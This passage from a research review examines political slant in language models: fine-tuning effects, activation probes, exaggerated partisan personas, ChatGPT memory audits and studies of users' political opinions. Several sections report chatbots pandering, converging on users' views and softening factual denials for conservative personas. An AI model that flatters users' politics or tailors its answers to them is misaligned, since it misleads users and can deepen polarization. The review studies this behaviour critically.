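"General" may also be too broad, because right-wing training did not always produce the same kind of right-wing model. Graham and colleagues gave their models the 2021 edition of Germany's Wahl-O-Mat. The original model agreed most with the Greens. The copy trained on chatty right-wing economics agreed most with the pro-business FDP (77%), and the one trained on country music agreed most with the AfD (89%), the party furthest to the right. On the Political Compass, the economics copy moved right economically but stayed strongly libertarian on social questions, while the country-music copy became authoritarian.

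In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) separated politics into four dimensions: equality or markets, the world or the nation, liberty or authority, and progress or tradition. In Llama 3 8B, the internal patterns for pro-market statements, which count as right-wing, overlapped with those for pro-liberty statements, which count as left-wing. Training a model to favour markets might therefore make it more libertarian rather than more conservative, a difference that a single left–right score would not show.

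### A probe for party

Tam examined how ordinary post-training had already changed a model, rather than what fine-tuning could turn it into. The very different answers about abortion from the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B come from this study, which also compared the versions' internal activity.

Llama 3.1 8B processes text in 32 layers, and after each layer it represents every token as a list of 4,096 numbers. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the instruct version of the model and used these lists to train a linear probe. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, with the weights chosen so that the total predicts the author's party. At layer 18, a random Republican tweet scored higher than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time.

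For the comparison, Tam wrote 84 opening phrases. Many were about contested issues, and others were about history, science or everyday matters such as cooking a steak. Tam gave them all to both models and applied the layer-18 probe. Positive scores are in the direction of Republican tweets.

| | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.50 | −0.01 |
| Highest score | 1.25 | 0.39 |
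| Range | 1.75 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Post-training reduced the range by a factor of more than four. The base model produced both ends of its range when it continued phrases about the American Civil Liberties Union and the Heritage Foundation in each organisation's own voice. The instruct model described both organisations as an outsider would. The standard deviation, which depends less on two unusual prompts, fell by a factor of about 3.4.

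Tam then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of layer-18 numbers as a combination of 64 features from a dictionary of 32,768. Tam read the tweets that activated the most partisan features and found five features with recognisable political content, including attacks on President Biden and progressive advocacy about abortion and guns. These features were occasionally active in the base model, but all five were at zero for every prompt in the instruct model.

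Finally, Tam pushed both models' internal activity along two of these features and three features of writing style. When pushed towards anti-Biden rhetoric, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the instruct model still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that post-training left the model's knowledge of partisanship intact but cut its connection to what the model writes. The companion paper shows that altering the model's internal activity in other ways can undo such neutrality.

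### How much the probe can show

The probe is good evidence that the instruct model still holds information about party. This information has harmless uses, since a model that could not tell Republican from Democratic writing would be bad at summarising a debate or explaining a party's platform. The probe detects which party's writing a text resembles, but does not show which party the model would prefer.

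A high score can reflect the format of an answer rather than its politics. The instruct model's answers were balanced, yet their scores averaged 0.17, further in the Republican direction than the average Republican tweet (0.08). Tam attributes most of this offset to the average position of the congressional tweets used to train the autoencoder. The single feature that contributed most was one for formal writing with numbered points and cited sources, which happened to be more common in Republican tweets.

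The base model's scores are even harder to interpret because Tam trained the probe on the instruct model, and a direction that separates the parties there may not mean the same thing in the base model. The comparison supports the claim that scores became less varied along one fixed direction, but measuring how far left or right the base model was would require a probe trained on that model. The prompt format may also have contributed to the reduced variation. If the instruct model received the prompts as chat messages, they would all have ended with the same formatting tokens, which could have drawn the scores together.

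The evidence from the silent features is also somewhat uncertain. The autoencoder keeps only the 64 strongest features for each prompt and sets the rest to zero, so a feature at zero may be weak rather than absent. The five silent features were rarely active in the base model either, and the one for abortion and guns also responded to phrases about breakfast and buying a car. The pushing experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the activity directly, but it covered only 12 prompts.

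One direction may also not capture all of the model's partisanship. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam removed the probe's direction from the instruct model's activity while it wrote. Some answers became neutral, but others kept a progressive slant, and one argued that Medicare for All would be a step back for patients. One explanation Tam suggests is that partisanship spans several directions, which would fit the four dimensions that Hu and colleagues found. All of Tam's results come from this one small model. Larger models, or models whose developers want a distinctive political voice, may work differently.

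### Flattened answers and returning ideologies

General post-training and narrow fine-tuning had opposite effects on the political views that models expressed. Llama's post-training replaced a range of partisan voices with one even-handed style, while fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on a few hundred one-sided answers gave it a recognisable outlook on subjects those answers never mentioned. Both could happen if post-training mostly changes when a model uses its knowledge of partisan views. The model would still associate opinions on taxes, policing and country music with one another, as it learned to in pretraining, and fine-tuning on a small, consistent dataset could lead it to express them all again. General fine-tuning data can also be one-sided, but they contain few political examples among many other tasks, and mixing the one-sided answers with other data in this way weakened the shift in GPT-4.1.

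This affects the gap between political camps as well as slant. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned left- and right-wing copies of the same model only on economics, yet the copies ended up 0.52 apart on criminal justice, over half the length of the scale. If a progressive charity and a conservative one each fine-tuned the same assistant on their own material, their members could get very different answers on topics that neither charity had considered.

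Nobody has tested the whole proposed mechanism. Graham and colleagues could not look inside GPT-4.1, and Tam did not fine-tune Llama. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and looked inside it, but their training data were openly political. Fine-tuning the same model on the economics answers, and training separate probes on it before and after, would show whether fine-tuning reactivates the old partisan structure or teaches the model something new.

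## Models asked to speak as partisans

Without any fine-tuning, a user can make a model sound partisan by writing a persona into the prompt, for example by telling the model that it is a 45-year-old strong Republican. Market researchers use personas as quick substitutes for survey respondents, and social scientists put them into simulated social networks.

Asking a model to speak as a partisan tests how it represents each political camp, which is separate from the position it takes in its own voice. An assistant could discuss gun control evenly with every user and still produce a crude stereotype when told to play a gun owner. Researchers told the models to speak as partisans, so the results below don't show how chatbots answer ordinary political questions. They may be more relevant when a user asks what the other side thinks, although these studies tested imitation rather than explanation.

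In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate 11 social and political groups on the feeling thermometer. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, but ChatGPT's ratings varied less than people's did. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, note that the study also found simulated respondents to be more partisan than real ones within subgroups, which the overall averages did not show either.

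### Imitating real users of X

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, compared models' replies with those of particular people. They chose 1,186 users who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election on X, then asked six models to reply to the same posts as those users. One version of the prompt gave the model only a number for the user's political leaning. The other instead gave the user's name, profile text and 30 past posts. A classifier labelled each reply, human or generated, as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral.

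The past posts made a large difference. When DeepSeek imitated Republican users, about 45% of its replies were pro-Republican with the number alone, compared with 95% with the posts. For users whose posts leaned neither way, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

Those figures compare two prompts, so they don't show which came closer to the real users. The paper's counts of about 3,900 replies help show this. The table covers the larger DeepSeek and Gemini models.

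| | Pro-Democratic | Neutral | Pro-Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| The users' own replies | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| DeepSeek, given the leaning only | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| DeepSeek, given past posts | 63% | 8% | 29% |
| Gemini, given past posts | 42% | 36% | 22% |

Given only each user's leaning, DeepSeek produced nearly the right overall mix of partisan and neutral replies, though it often got individual users wrong. Given the users' posts, it matched users to sides much better but wrote almost no neutral replies. Part of this change may be in how openly the replies take sides. The classifier looks for explicit support for a party or candidate, so it could count a sarcastic remark as neutral even if any reader of the thread would understand it.

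Nudo and colleagues call this tendency to amplify a user's most noticeable traits "generative exaggeration". It also appeared in the style of the replies. Among pro-Democratic replies, 71% of DeepSeek's contained a hashtag, compared with 4% of those written by people. In one thread, a user had urged others to think before voting for Biden. The smaller Google model, imitating that user, wrote that "the radical left" was destroying "everything we hold dear".

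The evidence on hostility is more mixed. An automated classifier rated about 5% of the users' replies as toxic. Models given only a political leaning wrote few toxic replies, but Google's models exceeded the users' rate when given the users' past posts. Most models' replies were also more toxic than the typical post in the user's history. This comparison is less fair, since someone arguing about an election may well be ruder than usual.

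The researchers report that models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. The models did overuse Republican hashtags slightly more, but the reply counts fit that claim less well. When given users' past posts, all six models wrote more pro-Democratic replies than the users had, and fewer pro-Republican ones. The models may have exaggerated the style of Republican users while adding partisanship mainly on the Democratic side.

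### Wider gaps and narrower camps

A model that gives each party's most likely answer too often can widen the gap between two parties and shrink the spread within each. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a new tax, and the parties are the same size. A model that always gives the most likely answer would have every Democrat support the tax and every Republican oppose it. A model that only leans towards that answer might produce the figures in the middle column.

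| | Public | Model that leans towards the likely answer | Model that always gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats in favour | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Republicans in favour | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Everyone in favour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gap between parties (percentage points) | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| Spread within each party (standard deviation, in points) | 46 | 30 | 0 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 16% | 64% | 100% |

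A pollster who checked only the overall result would find no error. With longer answer scales, a model can distort the spread of opinion within the parties without distorting the gap between them. For example, if it gave every Democrat the Democratic average on a seven-point scale, and every Republican the Republican average, it would erase the spread but leave the gap unchanged. To find out whether real models distort both, researchers would have to measure the spread and the gap on the same answers.

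Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, used three American surveys: one on policy issues such as climate, banks and taxes; the General Social Survey; and one on federal spending. They gave a model the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of each respondent in their test samples, and had it answer the same questions. The figures below are multiples of the human value, so 1 would be a perfect match.

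| Model | Survey | Gap between parties | Spread within parties | Variation explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Policy issues | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General Social Survey | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Federal spending | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Policy issues | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma 4 26B | General Social Survey | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
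| Gemma 4 26B | Federal spending | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Policy issues | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

In all seven tests, the models' answers showed too wide a gap between the parties and too little spread within each party. When the researchers compared two samples of real people in the same way, the gap differed by at most 9% and the spread by at most 4%, so sampling error cannot explain the results. A low temperature cannot explain the results for Qwen and Gemma either, because the researchers drew answers in proportion to the models' own probabilities.

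The simulated partisans were also too consistent across issues. Their opinions on unrelated topics, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. Many real voters, especially those who pay little attention to politics, combine views from both parties, but few of the simulated partisans did.

### Compression in Chile, France and Brazil

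Models might do better or worse outside the United States, which has two large parties and a great deal of English text about them. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) used choices that 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults had made between pairs of policy proposals. They gave three families of open models each person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale, then had the models choose between the same pairs, 20 per person.

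They used these choices to build a two-dimensional map that places people who make similar choices close together. The simulated people's positions on the fitted map had only 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance of the real people's positions. These percentages don't describe the variance of the raw answers. Because variance is a squared quantity, 6.2% of the human variance corresponds to a standard deviation about a quarter as large as the human one.

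In Chile, Qwen3-32B kept 59% of the distance between people's average left-wing and right-wing positions. The spread within each camp shrank much more, so the camps were more distinct than they were among people.

Labelling the ends of the political scale in the prompt changed the results. The original prompt gave a person's position as a number without saying which end was left. With that prompt, Qwen's pattern of left–right disagreement over the proposals in Chile ran roughly opposite to the real one, with a correlation of −0.44. When the researchers labelled the ends "extreme left" and "extreme right", the correlation rose to 0.41, but the divisions became 2.7 times as large as the human ones and the variance on the map fell from 6.2% to 1.6%. In France and Brazil, the labels also made the pattern of division more realistic, but the divisions were larger than among people and there was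 less variety.

This supports Bang and colleagues' result, though less directly. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia measured the divisions with one statistical model and the variety with another, and they tested the labels on a single language model, picked after seeing earlier results. The personas also had very little detail. At a temperature of zero, the model would produce the same answer to the same pair of proposals for any two Chileans of the same age, sex and political position, so some loss of variety was unavoidable.

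The models also predicted individuals poorly. In Chile they matched people's choices only 51% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple rule based on each proposal's popularity reached 68% on the choices held back for testing. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12% and 31% of the models' choices across the three countries, so the simulated publics were unstable as well as too uniform.

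### Richer personas and extra randomness

If thin personas caused the whole problem, more detail should fix it. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas from real European Social Survey respondents in 28 countries. Each persona contained 31 facts, including the respondent's circumstances and answers to 21 questions about values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions for every persona.

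The 31 facts accounted for 19% of the variation in people's answers. In the models' answers, the same facts produced variation equal to 62% (Gemini) and 47% (GPT-5-mini) of the total human variation. The researchers call this over-determination, meaning that the description determines the model's answer far more than it does the answer of the person described. The models' answers resembled the average answers of people with that profile, but their correlation with the actual person's answers was below 0.3.

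The models relied heavily on whichever fact in the persona was closest in meaning to the question. When GPT-5-mini was asked about personal responsibility for climate change, how much the persona cared about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable part of its answers. In people, that fact accounted for 25%, and country mattered more. These personas did not mention a party, so the study couldn't measure the gap between parties. But in a persona that includes a party, it is often the fact closest to a political question, which would help explain why the simulated Democrats and Republicans were so far apart.

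The loss of variety differed greatly between questions. In the most extreme case, GPT-5-mini described 88.6% of its personas as "quite interested" in politics, an answer that only 33.2% of people gave. Across all 15 questions, the most common answer made up an average of about 46% of the models' responses and 30% of people's. But on whether children should above all learn obedience, both models produced larger differences between personas than the entire variation among people. The loss of variety is therefore common but not universal, and a model can exaggerate the differences between types of people even when it gives too little variety within each type.

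Adding randomness doesn't restore the missing variation between individuals. When Suchecki and Florès asked the same GPT-5-mini personas the same questions three times, the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the profiles left unexplained. Bang and colleagues tried raising the temperature, giving personas invented life stories, and telling them not to follow a party line. These changes weakened the links between opinions on different issues, but mainly by making each persona inconsistent. With these changes, Qwen personas moved to the other side of the scale in 15% to 18% of cases when asked again, compared with 8.1% for real people asked again after ten days.

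Their own method gives each persona lasting differences from its party, such as being somewhat more conservative on climate than most of the party's supporters. On the policy survey, this lowered Qwen's switching rate to 7.4% and made its opinions on unrelated issues only about 1.1 times as correlated as people's. But the method also adjusts the answers to match real poll results for each party, so the resulting gap between parties comes from the polls and isn't evidence that the model represents partisans more accurately.

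These errors can mislead anyone who tests political messages on simulated voters. Bang and colleagues used personas to repeat an experiment in which news stories had shifted people's views on the relevant spending by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Ordinary Qwen personas shifted by 0.64 and Gemma personas by 0.45. A campaign that tested its messages on these personas would think the messages several times more persuasive than they are.

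### Do larger models make better partisans?

Larger models have not been reliably better at this. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced model that Bang and colleagues tested, had the widest gap and the most uniform parties. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-6.1 Sol answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. The other two models are similar in size, yet Gemma's parties were much more uniform than Qwen's.

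Fuentes-Jofre and Candia compared three sizes within each of three model families and found that larger models did not improve steadily on every measure. In the results from X, the larger Gemini and Mistral models kept more neutral replies than the smaller ones when given a user's past posts, but the larger DeepSeek model kept fewer. Larger models also tended to exceed the toxicity of those posts by more. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested how well 18 models, from very small ones to commercial cloud systems, predicted Americans' policy opinions. Performance varied widely, and they found weaknesses in predicting subgroups and severe sensitivity to prompt wording.

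A more capable model could even produce a more consistent stereotype. A weak model may stop answering as a Republican halfway through a survey, while a strong one follows the instruction in every answer. The strong model would then be better at following the prompt but not necessarily better at representing Republicans, and none of these studies separates the two skills.

### Where the caricature is smaller or still useful

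Exaggeration also depends on what the simulated partisans have to do. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) simulated games in which people share money with members of either party or entrust money to them. It compared four ways of writing personas, and its own method came closest overall to the favouritism that real partisans showed. In one simulated version of a 2014 experiment, the human and simulated figures for Democrats differed by only 0.06 (0.72 against 0.66). In simulations of a 2019 experiment, the same method made Republicans favour their own party more than the other three methods did, whichever model was used. The paper treats this as an improvement, apparently because the other personas had understated Republicans' favouritism.

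A chatbot's exaggerated portrayal of a partisan can also be more accurate than what people already believe. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans answered six questions about environmental values and guessed how a typical supporter of the other party would answer. Chatbots playing a Democrat and a Republican both gave more extreme answers than real partisans, but the Republican chatbot's answers were much closer to those of real Republicans than the Democrats' guesses were. A Democrat who believed the chatbot would have ended up with a less exaggerated view of Republicans, though still an exaggerated one.

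### When simulated people talk to one another

Simulations of groups add another source of error, because the agents (the models playing each person) react to one another. Results differ on whether such groups polarize. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Chuang and colleagues in which networks of agents drifted towards consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for one's existing view. It also cites a 2025 study by Piao and colleagues in which thousands of agents formed their own networks and polarized.

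In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Agents started in two camps, one with high opinions and one with low opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, and saw one another's numbers. Without special instructions, the gap between the camps shrank to 38–55% of its original size. With instructions that induced confirmation bias, the gap stayed about the same. No model moved away from an opponent's view in these tests.

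Agreement in such a group can come from the agents' influence on one another or from the model's own default opinion. To tell these apart, Yang started groups from different average opinions. If the agents were only influencing one another, groups that started higher should also finish higher, and they did on debatable claims about remote work, social media and nuclear power. On the claim that vaccines are harmful, groups of GPT-5.5 or Claude agents ended about 27 points below their starting average, and on the claim that the Earth is flat, they ended about 46 points below. Gemini agents averaged their starting opinions, even on the flat Earth claim.

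A simulation of people who distrust vaccines is flawed if it drifts towards the evidence on vaccines, though this is hardly a fault in a chatbot. The same drift may affect political arguments in other settings. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agents told to argue for a perspective gradually move towards the model's own biases.

The form of the conversation also mattered. When Yang had groups of six agents discuss an issue in words instead of exchanging numbers, the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups finished within about 5 points of agreement, while the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups stayed 59 to 76 points apart. Claims that AI agents naturally reach consensus or polarize therefore need to specify both the model and how the agents communicate.

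When agents do form partisan camps, their personas may be the cause. Michailidis and colleagues simulated a version of Twitter with 500 agents based on ANES respondents. The researchers turned a rating of 10 or below on the feeling thermometer into a statement such as "You hate Donald Trump", and a rating of 90 or above into a statement of love. Before the agents interacted, the gap between their ratings of the two parties was already 15 points larger than in the survey. Once the simulation ran, almost no agents followed a member of the other party.

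The researchers then deleted parts of the personas and left the platform unchanged. Removing the love and hate statements brought the party ratings back to the survey level but barely reduced segregation in the follow network. Removing the party label as well produced the largest rise in cross-party following. When past votes were also removed, cross-party following approached the 21.5% that an earlier study had found among US state legislators on Twitter. The agents still had political concerns and ideologies, such as "slightly liberal". Deleting the same statements only from the public profiles that other agents could see had little effect, so the near-total segregation came mainly from the agents' private instructions.

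No version of the personas matched every human benchmark. By the time Democratic agents followed members of the other party at a realistic rate, their ratings of the two parties were closer together than real people's. The researchers also told half the agents that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it. This did not change political segregation, but agents began to sort themselves by their view of soccer as the personas included fewer political statements. One explanation is that a survey records an opinion but not how much the person cares about it, whereas a model treats each statement in a persona as an instruction to act on.

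Models make similar errors when they generate friendship networks, though not always in the same direction. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2026) had 100 personas choose friends from among themselves and compared the choices with what the real respondents had reported about their friends and family. Two Llama models and the larger Qwen model separated the parties too much. Llama 3.1 70B was off by more than one point on a five-point scale. Mistral 7B and the smaller Qwen model chose too few Republicans, even when playing Republicans.

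Some of the mismatch may come from the task. People don't choose their relatives, and they meet most friends through work or where they live, not by choosing from a list of strangers' politics. But the task can't explain why different models erred in different directions on it. Even when networks from one model had almost the same overall level of political sorting, the same persona could be connected to different mixes of Democrats and Republicans, so a realistic overall level doesn't guarantee realistic individual relationships.

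## What deployed chatbots say to different users

In most of the studies so far, researchers sent prompts directly to a model from an account with no history. ChatGPT users get a product with hidden instructions, search tools and, unless they switch it off, a memory that draws on their earlier conversations. Researchers at Princeton University tested that product in users' own accounts between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the US midterm elections. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports the preliminary results.

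### ChatGPT with and without its memory

The researchers recruited 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races and asked them about their politics, but did not share their answers with ChatGPT. A browser extension then asked ChatGPT election questions through each person's own account. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to choose in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living matters most.

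The extension asked every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Repeating each question under the same setting let the researchers measure how much ChatGPT's answers vary by chance. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without access to the memory setting.

Two answers differed by 0.12 standard deviations more, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale, when one of them used memory than when neither did. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. If the shift was equally large for both parties, memory moved the answers that Democrats and Republicans received 0.20 standard deviations apart, or a little under 0.2 points.

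ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since memory made no substantial difference to their tone or sources. A user who saw only one answer would have been unlikely to notice the slant.

An average of 0.10 could come from a small shift for everyone or a large shift for the few people who had already discussed politics with ChatGPT. The average may also understate how much ChatGPT tailors its answers. Even with memory off, a model can often access the user's name, approximate location and usage data, so the comparison answers were not fully impersonal. The researchers also wrote the questions, but real conservatives and liberals might word the same question differently and then argue with the reply.

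The audit's main advantage is that it used real accounts. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* had tested ChatGPT's memory with invented political personas, but a real user's memory may hold years of unpolitical material, such as recipes and homework, with only an occasional remark about taxes. But people who let researchers install a browser extension may not be typical users, and the audit covered only one product over four days.

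### How many people ask chatbots about politics

Estimates of how many Americans use AI for election information range from 8% of adults in a Pew Research survey to 40% in one by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. The Center for Information Technology Policy, which cites both, attributes the difference to how the question is asked. Either figure may leave out people who read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and 65% of Americans say they see these summaries at least sometimes.

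General chatbot use is much higher. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, cites company figures of over 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and over a billion monthly users for Gemini. A Pew survey from spring 2026 found that half of American adults have used a chatbot and a quarter use one daily.

Elections are a small part of what people ask chatbots about. *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, an analysis of user conversations by the marketing company Evertune, counted about 650,000 prompts a week about Republicans or Democrats in August 2026, but only about 40,000 about the midterms. Between 70% and 85% of the people who wrote these prompts used ChatGPT, so its behaviour matters more than any other chatbot's.

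### Simulated partisans who argue back

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) gave ChatGPT many political cues, while the Princeton questions had added none to those it already had. (Bisbee and Clinton also led the 2024 study in which ChatGPT played survey respondents.) Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played five users, ranging from a populist right-wing activist to a progressive one, in three tones of voice. In each of the 15 combinations, DeepSeek talked to ChatGPT-4o and to Grok 100 times about immigration, elections and vaccines.

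The simulated users tried to convert the chatbot to a list of positions without naming their ideology. They ended the conversation with one code word if they thought they had succeeded and another if they gave up. *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots converged towards the user's view in 60–90% of conversations. Across the 15 combinations of persona and tone, the agreement rate ranged from 50% to 98%.

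These rates are less alarming than they sound, because many of the positions are compatible. One conservative persona held that voter ID is a reasonable safeguard, and one liberal persona held that US elections are overwhelmingly secure. A chatbot could agree with both without contradicting itself, although each user would hear only the claim they already believed. DeepSeek also judged for itself when it had won the argument, and a model instructed to persuade may decide that too soon.

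The factual questions at the end of each conversation are a stricter test. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020, ChatGPT explicitly said "no" in over 85% of its replies to centrist and liberal personas, but in only about 60–70% of its replies to the most conservative one. The softer replies typically acknowledged "concerns" before explaining that investigations had found no evidence, so the conservative persona got a weaker denial but seldom a different factual answer. ChatGPT's answers about the main cause of global warming and whether vaccines do more harm than good did not vary with the persona's politics.

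Both chatbots also recommended more conservative news sources to conservatives and more liberal ones to liberals, though Grok offered Fox News to a wider range of personas than ChatGPT did. Grok recommended books by the economist Thomas Piketty only to the progressive activist. ChatGPT gave that same persona 39% of its recommendations for health-food restaurants, compared with 20% under an even split.

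Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound, because DeepSeek expressed its politics more clearly and consistently than most people would. Longer conversations made little difference. Over ten turns, the similarity between the chatbot's wording and the user's rose by about 0.016, on a measure that was mostly between 0.65 and 0.80.

### Users who state their politics

Users can signal their politics most directly by stating them. Researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil tested 21 models with a left-wing user, a right-wing user and a user whose politics were unknown. All 21 moved towards the user's side, according to *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026). When the models knew nothing about the user, 20 were left of the midpoint, some only slightly, and Grok 4.1 was to the right.

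The researchers ranked the models with a "chameleon index", which measures how much their answers changed with the user. Llama 3.1 8B changed least, while Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 Nano changed most. Model size alone did not explain the ranking. A weaker model may score low because it makes less use of what a prompt reveals about the user, so a low score is not necessarily a sign of principle.

Answers to left- and right-wing users also differed by topic, more on public safety and the economy than on corruption, justice and democratic institutions. The researchers suspect that developers' safety rules keep answers on the second group of topics consistent. Such rules could also explain why ChatGPT's answers about vaccines stayed steady, since a mistake there could hurt someone and embarrass the company.

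*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), led by Sarah Cen at MIT, found similar results during the presidential campaign. The study put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost every day from July to November and collected over 16 million responses. Telling a model "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" changed its answers, and the size of the change varied between models (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*).

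The long run of data also shows how quickly an audit can go out of date. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models associated Biden less with almost every adjective except "incompetent", and associated Donald Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers note that other events could have caused these changes. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* presents the analyses as examples of what others could do with the public dataset.

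*German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect* (Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) had already found that chatbots echoed simulated German voters. *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for a model's capacity to adapt its political answers to what a user supplies. One plausible cause of this adaptation is preference training that rewards agreement.

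### How answers can mirror users and still moderate them

One simulation seems to contradict all this. *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Burn-Murdoch, *Financial Times*, March 2026) used tens of thousands of survey responses to test how the main chatbots steer conversations about politics and society. Every chatbot nudged people away from the most extreme positions. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered towards the centre-left and Grok towards the centre-right. When the chatbots knew users' politics, they still pushed hardliners on both sides towards the centre on average.

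Mirroring and moderation are compatible because they involve different comparisons. A chatbot mirrors its users if it gives people on the left and right different answers. It moderates them if its answers are less extreme than the views they started with. A simple formula allows for both:

position of the answer = c + k × (position of the user),

where c is the chatbot's own leaning and k is how closely it follows the user. If k is 0, everyone gets the same answer, and if k is 1 and c is 0, everyone gets their own opinion back. In the invented example below, positions run from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and the chatbot leans slightly left (c = −1).

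| User | Answer if the chatbot ignores the user's politics (k = 0) | Answer if it partly follows them (k = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Far left, −9 | −1 | −3.7 |
| Mild left, −1 | −1 | −1.3 |
| Mild right, +1 | −1 | −0.7 |
| Far right, +9 | −1 | +1.7 |

In the last column, the answers to the two hardliners are 5.4 points apart. The gap would be zero if the chatbot ignored users' politics, so an auditor who compares the answers with each other would find mirroring. But the hardliners' own views are 18 points apart, so an auditor who compares the answers with the users' views would find moderation. Timoneda's abortion conversations with GPT-5.5 seem to be a real example of this pattern, since strong conservatives received a more conservative answer than liberals did, but that answer was still a compromise.

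The example also reproduces the pattern in the *Financial Times*. Users to the right of −1.4 get an answer to the left of their own view, and users further left get one to the right of theirs. Burn-Murdoch found that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged most people slightly left and pushed the far left toward the center. A chatbot with c = +1 would give the opposite pattern, which he found for Grok.

However, a chatbot can easily appear to moderate hardliners. No answer can be further out than the end of the scale, so even random answers would seem to pull people there inwards. People with mild views are more informative, because an answer can move them in either direction. In the example, the mildly left-wing user gets an answer slightly further left than their own view. If GPT nudges most people slightly left, some of them are probably left of centre already.

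Burn-Murdoch's evidence on conspiracy theories may be stronger. Claims about rigged elections, or about vaccines and autism, are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population, but the chatbots almost never agreed with these claims. This is consistent with the finding by Bisbee and colleagues that chatbots softened their denials for conservatives without abandoning them.

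Kotran concludes from this kind of evidence that AI might counteract the polarizing effects of social media. He argues that chatbot companies depend on lawyers, bankers and other professionals who need accurate answers, whereas social media companies profit from engagement. His argument applies only to people who consult a chatbot instead of scrolling a feed, since someone who does both still sees everything in the feed.

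### What simulated users cannot show

A simulation can compare a chatbot's answers with a person's views, but only experiments on people can show how they react to those answers. A hardliner who receives a centrist answer might reconsider, dismiss the chatbot as biased, or rephrase the question until they get an answer they like.

Simulated users also take part in every conversation the researcher assigns, whereas real people choose whether to ask about politics, and those with the strongest opinions may be the least likely to ask an open question. Bisbee and colleagues note that real political conversations with chatbots tend to be shorter, more colloquial and less carefully argued than DeepSeek's. These differences could explain why the Princeton audit found much subtler tailoring, although it also used different questions and a later version of ChatGPT. A study that gave the same questions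 to real users and to simulated copies of them would show how much the simulation exaggerates the tailoring.

### Did ChatGPT polarize Reddit?

Researchers can also study real people by comparing what they wrote before and after chatbots became available. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, using 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They first circulated the paper in January 2026 and revised it in August.

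The researchers used a difference-in-differences design. They measured how authors' comments changed between the three months before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and the three months after. They then subtracted the change between the same months a year earlier, to remove any change that happens every winter.

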